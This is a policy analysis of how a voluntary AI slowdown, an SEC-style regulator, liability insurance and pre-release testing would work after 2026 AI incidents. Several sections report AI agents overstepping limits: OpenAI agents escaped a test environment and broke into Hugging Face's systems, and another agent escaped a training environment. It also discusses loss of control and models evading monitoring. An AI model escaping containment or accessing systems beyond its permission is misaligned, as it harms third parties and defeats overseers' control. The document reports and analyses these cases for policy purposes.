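# Policy responses to dangerous AI capabilities: how a voluntary slowdown, an SEC-style regulator, liability insurance and mandatory pre-release testing would work, and which are likely to be adopted

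## The four policy options and the capabilities that prompted them

When AI models become able to contribute to mass harm, a government can do nothing or, at the other extreme, ban further development or take over the companies doing it. Four options lie in between. Developers can voluntarily slow down. Congress can set up a regulator modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises American financial markets. Legislators can make developers pay for the damage their models do and require them to insure against it, or they can require testing of each new model before its public release.

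The policies concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A statute needs a more precise definition, which drafters usually base on training compute (the amount of computation used to build the model), the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in tests. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 uses tests. It requires federal agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber capability and decide at what point a system becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Compute and revenue are easier to check but are poor indicators of danger. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but nobody knows whether a model meets it until the model has been tested.

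A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking critical computer systems or acting outside human control. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, an official page of the Commerce Department's standards institute, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not list loss of control, although the incident that alarmed Washington in the summer of 2026 was of that kind.

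The federal office that tests for such capabilities is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It cannot require developers to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On September 29 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and CAISI became CAISSI, though most writing about the office uses the older abbreviation.

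Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, matters to all four options. American states have been far more active on AI than Congress. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. Most of those laws cover matters such as deepfakes or bias in hiring, but California and New York have passed acts on the safety of frontier models. When Congress takes up any of the four options, it therefore also has to decide whether the states may keep their own laws.

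### The events of 2026

On April 7, 2026, the developer Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against general release and, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By October it was offering later Mythos models to security professionals who passed its vetting.

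The announcement changed the politics in Washington, though it may not have been the only cause. The Trump administration had tried to keep regulation to a minimum, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) credits Mythos in particular with the White House's reversal. But a plan for Pentagon-led testing of AI in government was under way before Mythos appeared, according to one of the sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). An earlier draft of the executive order that followed in June would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release. The final order provides for up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees.

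The second event became public on July 16, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no tampering with the public models on its site and did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own agents were responsible and called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI staff had been measuring how good several models were at hacking, with the usual safeguards reduced, and the agents had left their test environment and reached the internet.

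OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that examined the records at OpenAI's request, counted about 700 agents that took part.

The reported damage was modest. OpenAI's customers lost no data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot". Some coverage, including Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, named the cloud company Modal Labs as a second victim. Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face's correction that the agents had got into an application that a Modal customer ran, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The incident caused alarm because no person had directed the attack. Forlini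 pointed out that a similar failure might next hit a bank or a hospital.

OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training. Within two days of the company's announcement, a House "kill switch" bill was unveiled that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

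The two events pose different problems for legislators. The danger with Mythos was what outsiders might do with the model, so the right point to intervene was the decision to release it. In the Hugging Face case, the harm came before any release, and the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. A rule that applies only when a company brings a model to market would not have covered the prototype.

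### From no action to nationalisation

The options can be ranked roughly by how much the law restricts a developer's decisions. The least restrictive is no action, which leaves a company free to train and release what it likes, subject to the general law. A small step up is the accord that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), meaning that no court will enforce it.

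A voluntary slowdown is also at this end of the scale, since a developer that pauses may resume whenever it chooses. It can still be the most expensive of the four options for the developer, because halting a large training run costs more than filing reports with an agency. The scale therefore measures compulsion and is a poor guide to how much each option slows development.

Liability with compulsory insurance lets a developer build and release anything at any time, provided it can buy insurance and answer for any damage in court. The pressure on developers comes from the price of insurance. If no insurer will cover a developer, however, the requirement amounts almost to a ban, imposed by private insurers.

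An SEC-style regulator would oversee companies more closely, requiring developers to disclose risks, follow safety rules and admit inspectors whether or not anything had gone wrong. The regulator could delegate some of this work to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that an industry funds and a public agency supervises. In the basic version, a company would still choose its own release date without needing permission.

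Mandatory pre-release testing takes away some of that control over timing. In a mild form, the developer must submit the model, wait for the results and perhaps publish them, and may then release it. In a strict form, an official can refuse the release, which makes the test a licence. The options beyond this, in increasing order of strictness, are licences for training itself; a moratorium, under which nobody may develop more capable models for a time; and nationalisation, under which the state owns or runs the work and private developers decide nothing.

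The order of the middle steps depends on how the laws are written. A testing law that requires only a report would restrict companies less than a regulator with the power to suspend their operations.

| Option | Who acts | What triggers it | What it compels | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary slowdown | One or more developers | The developer's own judgement that a model is too risky | Nothing in law | Before |
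| SEC-style regulator | A federal agency, perhaps with an SRO | A company or model crossing a legal threshold | Disclosure, compliance with safety rules, inspection | Mainly before; penalties follow violations |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Courts, insurers and injured parties | Insurance: covered activity. Liability: harm and a lawsuit | Proof of cover; compensation | Both |
| Mandatory pre-release testing | A government office or approved auditor | A planned release | Access to the model; in strict versions, delay or refusal | Before |

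The last column matters more for catastrophic harm than for most kinds. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and pre-release testing as preventive, and liability as both preventive and remedial, because court awards compensate victims and the prospect of them gives companies a reason to take care. They argue that prevention is worth more when harm is irreversible or, as with an attack on critical infrastructure, happens too fast for anyone to respond. The argument against prevention is that lawmakers must guess the harm in advance and may forbid too much, because the technology has so many uses. Preventive rules also put the initial cost on developers, who usually pass it on to customers, while rules that apply only after harm leave victims to bear the loss first and then seek compensation.

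### Five tests of tractability

Tractability is how feasible a measure is to adopt and run. It depends on five tests, and failing just one can make a measure intractable.

The first is whether an official already has the legal authority to act or needs a new statute. Trump's June order does not provide that authority for compulsory testing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The authority for such a requirement would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly an act of Congress.

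Political support is harder to gauge because the public and the administration disagree. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration's hands-off approach puts it at odds with most Americans, who are sceptical of AI's benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His argument against slowing down has much less force against an insurance requirement, so support has to be judged for each option separately.

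Technical readiness means that the tools an option depends on exist and produce results good enough to act on. Testers need to be able to measure danger, and insurers need to be able to put a price on it. Some of the basic methods are still in draft. For example, NIST is inviting comments until February 22, 2027 on how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user.

Administrative capacity depends on staff, money and independence, and the United States starts with little of it. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and by November the office had only an acting head. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI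 safety* (2026). The same article said the office had stopped publishing its research, but the draft on uplift suggests that this is no longer quite true.

Finally, even a compulsory scheme depends to some degree on company cooperation, since developers hold the models and know them best. CAISI's evaluators often work on versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which developers now provide by agreement. But a company's lobbying can differ from its public position. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states while its leaders were warning of the dangers of racing ahead.

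None of the five tests measures whether an option would make a catastrophe less likely. The options most likely to be adopted may well not be those most likely to reduce risk, because measures that require the least of companies are the easiest to pass. The September accord needed no vote in Congress and the main developers signed it, yet by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Congress could likewise enact a testing law that applies only from release and so doesn't cover internal research models like OpenAI's prototype. Conversely, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos probably reduced risk for a while without any legislation, but it bound only Anthropic. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less interested in deploying them safely.

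## How a voluntary slowdown would work and what has held it back

A voluntary slowdown can take three forms. One company can hold back its own work because its safety framework requires it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Several companies can agree to limit how fast they all advance. Companies can also ask a government to develop the means of slowing everyone, without saying when to use them. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training, more than a thousand employees of leading developers petitioned the US government, and OpenAI and Anthropic began to debate a common limit in public. By early December the two companies had not agreed on one.

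### One company pausing alone

In a safety framework, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without better safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or chemical weapons. If tests find such a capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer is supposed to wait.

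Anthropic made the strongest promise to pause and later withdrew it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it judges both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new promise does not require a delay if Anthropic believes a competitor is ahead, however large the risk.

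OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and during development as well for models with "critical" capability. OpenAI has pledged to halt further development of a model with critical capability until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. Since a revision in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise much.

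Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level". Since September 2025 it has also called for reviews of large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The original version, published in May 2024, listed pausing deployment or development as a possible response when safeguards were not ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies have now made their precautions depend partly on what their rivals do.

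The best-documented pause so far is OpenAI's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this later stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. When OpenAI announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It announced no pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

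OpenAI used the pause to isolate its test environments from the internet and extend its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work monitored. The pause was expensive, but it covered only part of the company's research and lasted only weeks.

OpenAI's next model, Astra, tested the framework's pledge more directly. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. It continued work that met its strictest security requirements and put many other tasks on hold. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks later. The framework allows a critical model to proceed once safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI decides when they are, and it was rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

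Anthropic took the opposite position that month, arguing in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual roles, and that neither company was stopping. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. Keeping researchers can therefore give a company a reason of its own to slow down, though Freedman expected market pressure to help determine how long any slowdown lasts.

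OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

### Why each developer races

A simple game shows where that cost comes from. Suppose developers A and B compete for a market worth 10. If both slow down or both race, they split it evenly. If only one races, it takes 9 and the other gets 1. Racing also makes a catastrophe more likely, so each developer that races adds 3 to each developer's expected loss. The numbers are invented, and only the ranking of the resulting payoffs matters.

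| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (6 against 5) or races (−1 against −2). B faces the same choice, so both race and get −1 each, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Racing always brings A an extra 4 in the market and adds 3 to its expected loss. It also adds 3 to B's expected loss, which A has no commercial reason to count, and the table does not include harm to the public.

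A penalty greater than 1 outweighs what a developer gains by racing. The penalty has to be larger if cheating is hard to detect. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, it must exceed 4.

Verification by itself helps only if the developers choose repeatedly, because each can then slow down on condition that the other does. Suppose they choose every six months, and the contest has a 50% chance of continuing after each round. A developer that cheats gains 1 in each round until its rival notices. From then on both race, and the cheater gets −1 instead of 5, a loss of 6 per round. If the rival notices after one round, the cheater gains 1 and expects to lose 6. If the rival takes three rounds, the expected gain is 1.75 and the expected loss is 1.5, so cheating is the better choice. An agreement therefore needs inspections that detect cheating quickly relative to the pace of the race. It would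 be especially fragile if AI began to automate AI research, since a few months of undetected cheating might then decide the contest.

A large lead also weakens the incentive to race. Suppose A is so far ahead that racing would gain either developer only 1 in the market. Each would still lose 3 by racing, so both slow down without an agreement. But if B changes its mind and races, the lead shrinks, and the original payoffs return once B has caught up. Anthropic's promise to delay only when it is ahead fits this case.

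The game leaves out disagreement about the danger. A developer that expected to lose 5 from racing would slow down alone. One that thought its safeguards had brought the loss close to zero would see little reason to join even a joint slowdown, and Anthropic made a similar argument in August. Better evidence about the risk could therefore change developers' behaviour without a new law.

### What a common limit would measure

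An agreement to slow down needs a quantity to limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, November 23, 2026). A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the proposal in a broader plan.

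A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over a text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have an average loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

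Under Altman and Brockman's plan, a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also did not propose stopping development, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

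A limit based on perplexity has advantages over the more familiar limit on training compute. Developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount of compute, and a compute limit doesn't account for those gains. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes two METR staff members who welcomed OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores, one of them for this reason. A developer also knows a model's perplexity after pretraining, before reinforcement learning makes it more capable, so a limit could apply early.

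Comparing models from different companies is harder. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their average losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. Differences in training data, which thezvi also mentions, are harder to correct for.

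Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news summary by 凤凰网科技, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

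OpenAI's own figures support this objection. thezvi observes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer was also a pause in reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit would not restrict.

Kaplan also argued that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as their developers intended. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

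Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but they depend more on judgement, so two companies could measure them differently in good faith. Perplexity seems useful as one of several warning signs, but too easy to get around as the only limit.

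### Checking, ending and enforcing an agreement

Developers would have to let someone check their figures, and Anthropic has taken some steps towards this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify its practices and report incidents.

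METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how far such access goes at present. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. But according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and every party to a slowdown would share it, so rivals would have to accept an evaluator's word on whether a company had kept to the limit, without seeing the proof.

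The parties would also have to decide when a slowdown ends. A fixed date is easy to check, but a milestone, such as the ability to monitor a model reliably, is more closely tied to safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, described pacing as giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. But a company that wants to resume has an incentive to conclude that it has met the milestone, and researchers do not yet have a dependable test of whether a model will behave as intended. If companies stop training but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they may also advance faster when the slowdown ends.

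If a company cheats, the simplest response is for the others to resume work, as in the repeated game. This requires no administration, but it ends the slowdown for everyone. Companies could instead agree on financial penalties, or a government could make the limits compulsory. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

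An agreement among American companies gives foreign developers no reason to slow down and may give them a chance to catch up. Governments could cap the computation used in training and enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and inspecting how their owners use them. That would require a treaty, at least between the United States and China.

### Antitrust law

American companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as automatically illegal, including those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A plaintiff would probably call a joint slowdown a restriction of output, since it would delay customers'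 access to better models.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said they were slowing down because competition had made AI dangerous would be making much the same claim.

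Two antitrust cases involving carmakers more closely resemble an agreement about the pace of development. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American manufacturers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. Fifty years later the department investigated even an agreement to do more for the environment, in which four carmakers had promised California that they would meet stricter emission standards than the federal government wanted. It dropped the investigation after a few months.

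Companies can lower the antitrust risk by acting separately. A developer can legally adopt and publish its own limit, even if rivals later do the same. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea this way, with each developer using the measure "individually". An outside evaluator could collect confidential data from each company and publish only whether that company was within its limit, so that competitors did not exchange plans. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an arrangement, though a favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses.

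Only Congress can remove the antitrust risk altogether. It has granted similar protection before, in the Defense Production Act, which gave companies a defence for certain agreements made at the government's request. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to coordinate pandemic supplies. Even a voluntary slowdown could therefore need legislation.

### Asking Washington for the means to slow down

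Competitors run much less legal risk when they lobby together than when they agree among themselves to slow down. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine allows them to jointly ask the government for a rule even if it would restrain competition. "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026, was a request of this kind.

Its signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They were mainly concerned that AI systems would take over designing their successors and improve faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy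 Network, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, had talked to many of the signatories and found that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with support from a third party.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). A week later the total had passed 1,300, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the statement in calling for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which may explain why so many rivals could sign and why the request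 committed none of them to anything.

The statement followed earlier appeals from the companies. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

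In September the calls became more urgent. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that no developer's methods for aligning and monitoring its models were good enough to justify continuing at "maximum speed" for long. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios. Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

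AI-related shares fell around the world on September 14 after leaders of some of the largest companies called for a slower pace, according to a Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Axios had reported in the summer that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A long pause therefore threatened many people's savings, as well as the public share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing.

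The administration did not take up the request for a way to slow down. Trump responded to the September calls by saying existing powers were adequate. Altman has since tried to attach the perplexity proposal to the September 29 White House accord, in which the companies agreed to establish safety standards.

### The objection that China will not pause

The administration's main objection, made by Treasury Secretary Bessent, is that China will not pause. He added that "nothing else matters" if the Chinese pull ahead. If he is right, B in the game above will race whatever A does, so A should race too and take −1 instead of −2.

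This is a strong argument against an unconditional American pause, but a weaker one against a conditional pause, in which American developers would slow down only if inspectors could confirm that Chinese developers were doing the same. Some of the experts Nolan describes propose such a deal, with mutual limits and verification like those in nuclear weapons agreements. Bessent's prediction may be right for China as things stand, but by the same reasoning, every developer will race when nobody can check on the others. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to check, and developing them would not slow American companies.

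Another answer is that the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead. How long it could pause depends on the size of that lead, and Axios notes that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights have been narrowing the gap. The administration has already accepted some delay. In the early summer Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of another model because of officials' concerns. Those delays affected access to finished models, however, and a slowdown in training might reduce the lead more.

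Advocates of slowing down also argue that being first wouldn't protect a country if its own developer lost control of a powerful model, because it would suffer along with everyone else. Whether this argument outweighs Bessent's concern depends on how likely loss of control is, and people who have worked on the same systems disagree about that. Bessent's concern is weakest for pauses like OpenAI's in August, which lasted a few weeks and which the company used partly to secure its systems.

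### The Asilomar precedent

Scientists have paused dangerous research voluntarily before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. Most experiments could resume in laboratories whose precautions matched the risk, but the most dangerous remained off limits.

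The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments worked partly because it was narrow and short. Biologists knew which experiments it covered, and seven months after the letter proposing it, they had a plan for resuming. The scientists who signed that letter also gave up work of their own. Paul Berg, who led the group, had already put off an experiment with a tumour virus after a colleague objected. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" gave up nothing. When an open letter in March 2023 asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, no leading company did.

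The analogy is weakest on funding. In 1974 most of the researchers worked at universities on public grants, and at worst a delay meant losing scientific priority. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American work, issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded. No public funder has similar power over AI companies, which raise their money from investors who expect rapid growth. The biologists could also define a forbidden experiment by its ingredients, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The same training run may make a model better at both medical assistance and hacking.

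The early recombinant DNA industry is a closer parallel. The 1976 guidelines did not bind private companies, and bills in Congress to extend them to industry failed. Companies mostly followed them anyway. By then the rules were becoming easier to follow, because the harms that Berg and the others feared had not appeared and the National Institutes of Health was relaxing its requirements.

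## A regulator modelled on the SEC, or an industry body under its supervision

AI developers have made their safety promises partly conditional on what rivals do, and nobody outside the companies can enforce them. A regulator could hold every developer to the same rules. One model is the SEC, which has supervised American financial markets since 1934 and leaves much of the daily work to industry-funded private bodies. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive was promoting a version of this model for AI, and the Treasury secretary had helped develop another. By the end of September the White House had chosen a voluntary accord instead.

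### How the SEC works

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them by filing a document that describes its business, finances and main risks. The SEC's staff check whether the disclosure is complete, not whether the shares are a good investment. If the document turns out to be misleading, the SEC can issue a stop order, which makes further sales illegal until the company corrects the document.

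The company must then publish annual and quarterly reports and announce certain important events within four business days. Since 2023 those events have included serious cyberattacks. The SEC can sue a company that lies to investors or leaves out something important, and courts can order the company to pay fines and give up any profits it made by doing so. The Justice Department prosecutes the worst cases.

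Financial firms face closer supervision. Brokers and investment advisers must register as firms, keep detailed records and let examiners inspect them, even when no one suspects wrongdoing.

The SEC delegates much of this work for brokers to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an SRO with more than 3,000 member firms. A broker must join it to trade securities. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA writes rules of conduct, which the SEC can approve or reject. A major change goes through public comment and often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the industry. A member can appeal within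 FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

### What the same powers would mean for AI

Most of these powers have a plausible equivalent for frontier developers. The table gives one possible translation.

| SEC power | Equivalent for a frontier developer | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company registers when it crosses a legal threshold, then registers each frontier model | Using an unregistered frontier model |
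| Compulsory disclosure | Reports on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, incidents and internal use of unreleased models | Leaving out a test that went badly |
| Examination | Inspectors see training records, monitoring logs and the models themselves | Refusing access or deleting logs |
| Stop order | The regulator suspends a release because the safety report was misleading | Continuing to offer the model |
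| Penalties | Fines, or a ban on certain work | None; these follow from the other violations |

Companies publish most of what they file with the SEC, because investors need it. A frontier developer could not publish everything, since a full account of how a model helps someone build a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, recommends three levels of disclosure. The public would see ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings about its own model, and the government would classify the details of dangerous capabilities. The article, co-written by Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, also warns that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies.

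Reporting deadlines help only with incidents that a company has noticed. The SEC's four-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks starts when the company decides that an attack was important enough to report. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and such a deadline would not have shortened that time. A rule requiring continuous monitoring of agents might have, and an examiner could check that the monitoring worked.

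The analogy is weakest for stop orders. A company may sell very risky shares as long as it describes the risk accurately, and on the same principle a developer could release a very dangerous model if it disclosed the danger. An investor who reads the warning can decline to buy, but the victims of a biological attack that the model made possible could not avoid the risk that way. An AI regulator would therefore need some power to judge whether a model is safe, which would bring it close to licensing. It would also have to act before a developer published a model's weights, the numbers that define the model, because anyone can copy them afterwards.

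### Using the existing SEC or creating a new agency

Ilan Strauss and co-authors would build on the SEC's existing disclosure rules, which require public companies to disclose much of what is "material". In 1976 the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. The SEC could tell developers which test results, incidents and safeguards it expects them to disclose under these rules. This would not require a new agency, and misleading investors is already illegal.

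Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a planned share offering warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Such a broad warning may protect a company from lawsuits, but it does not help anyone judge a particular model.

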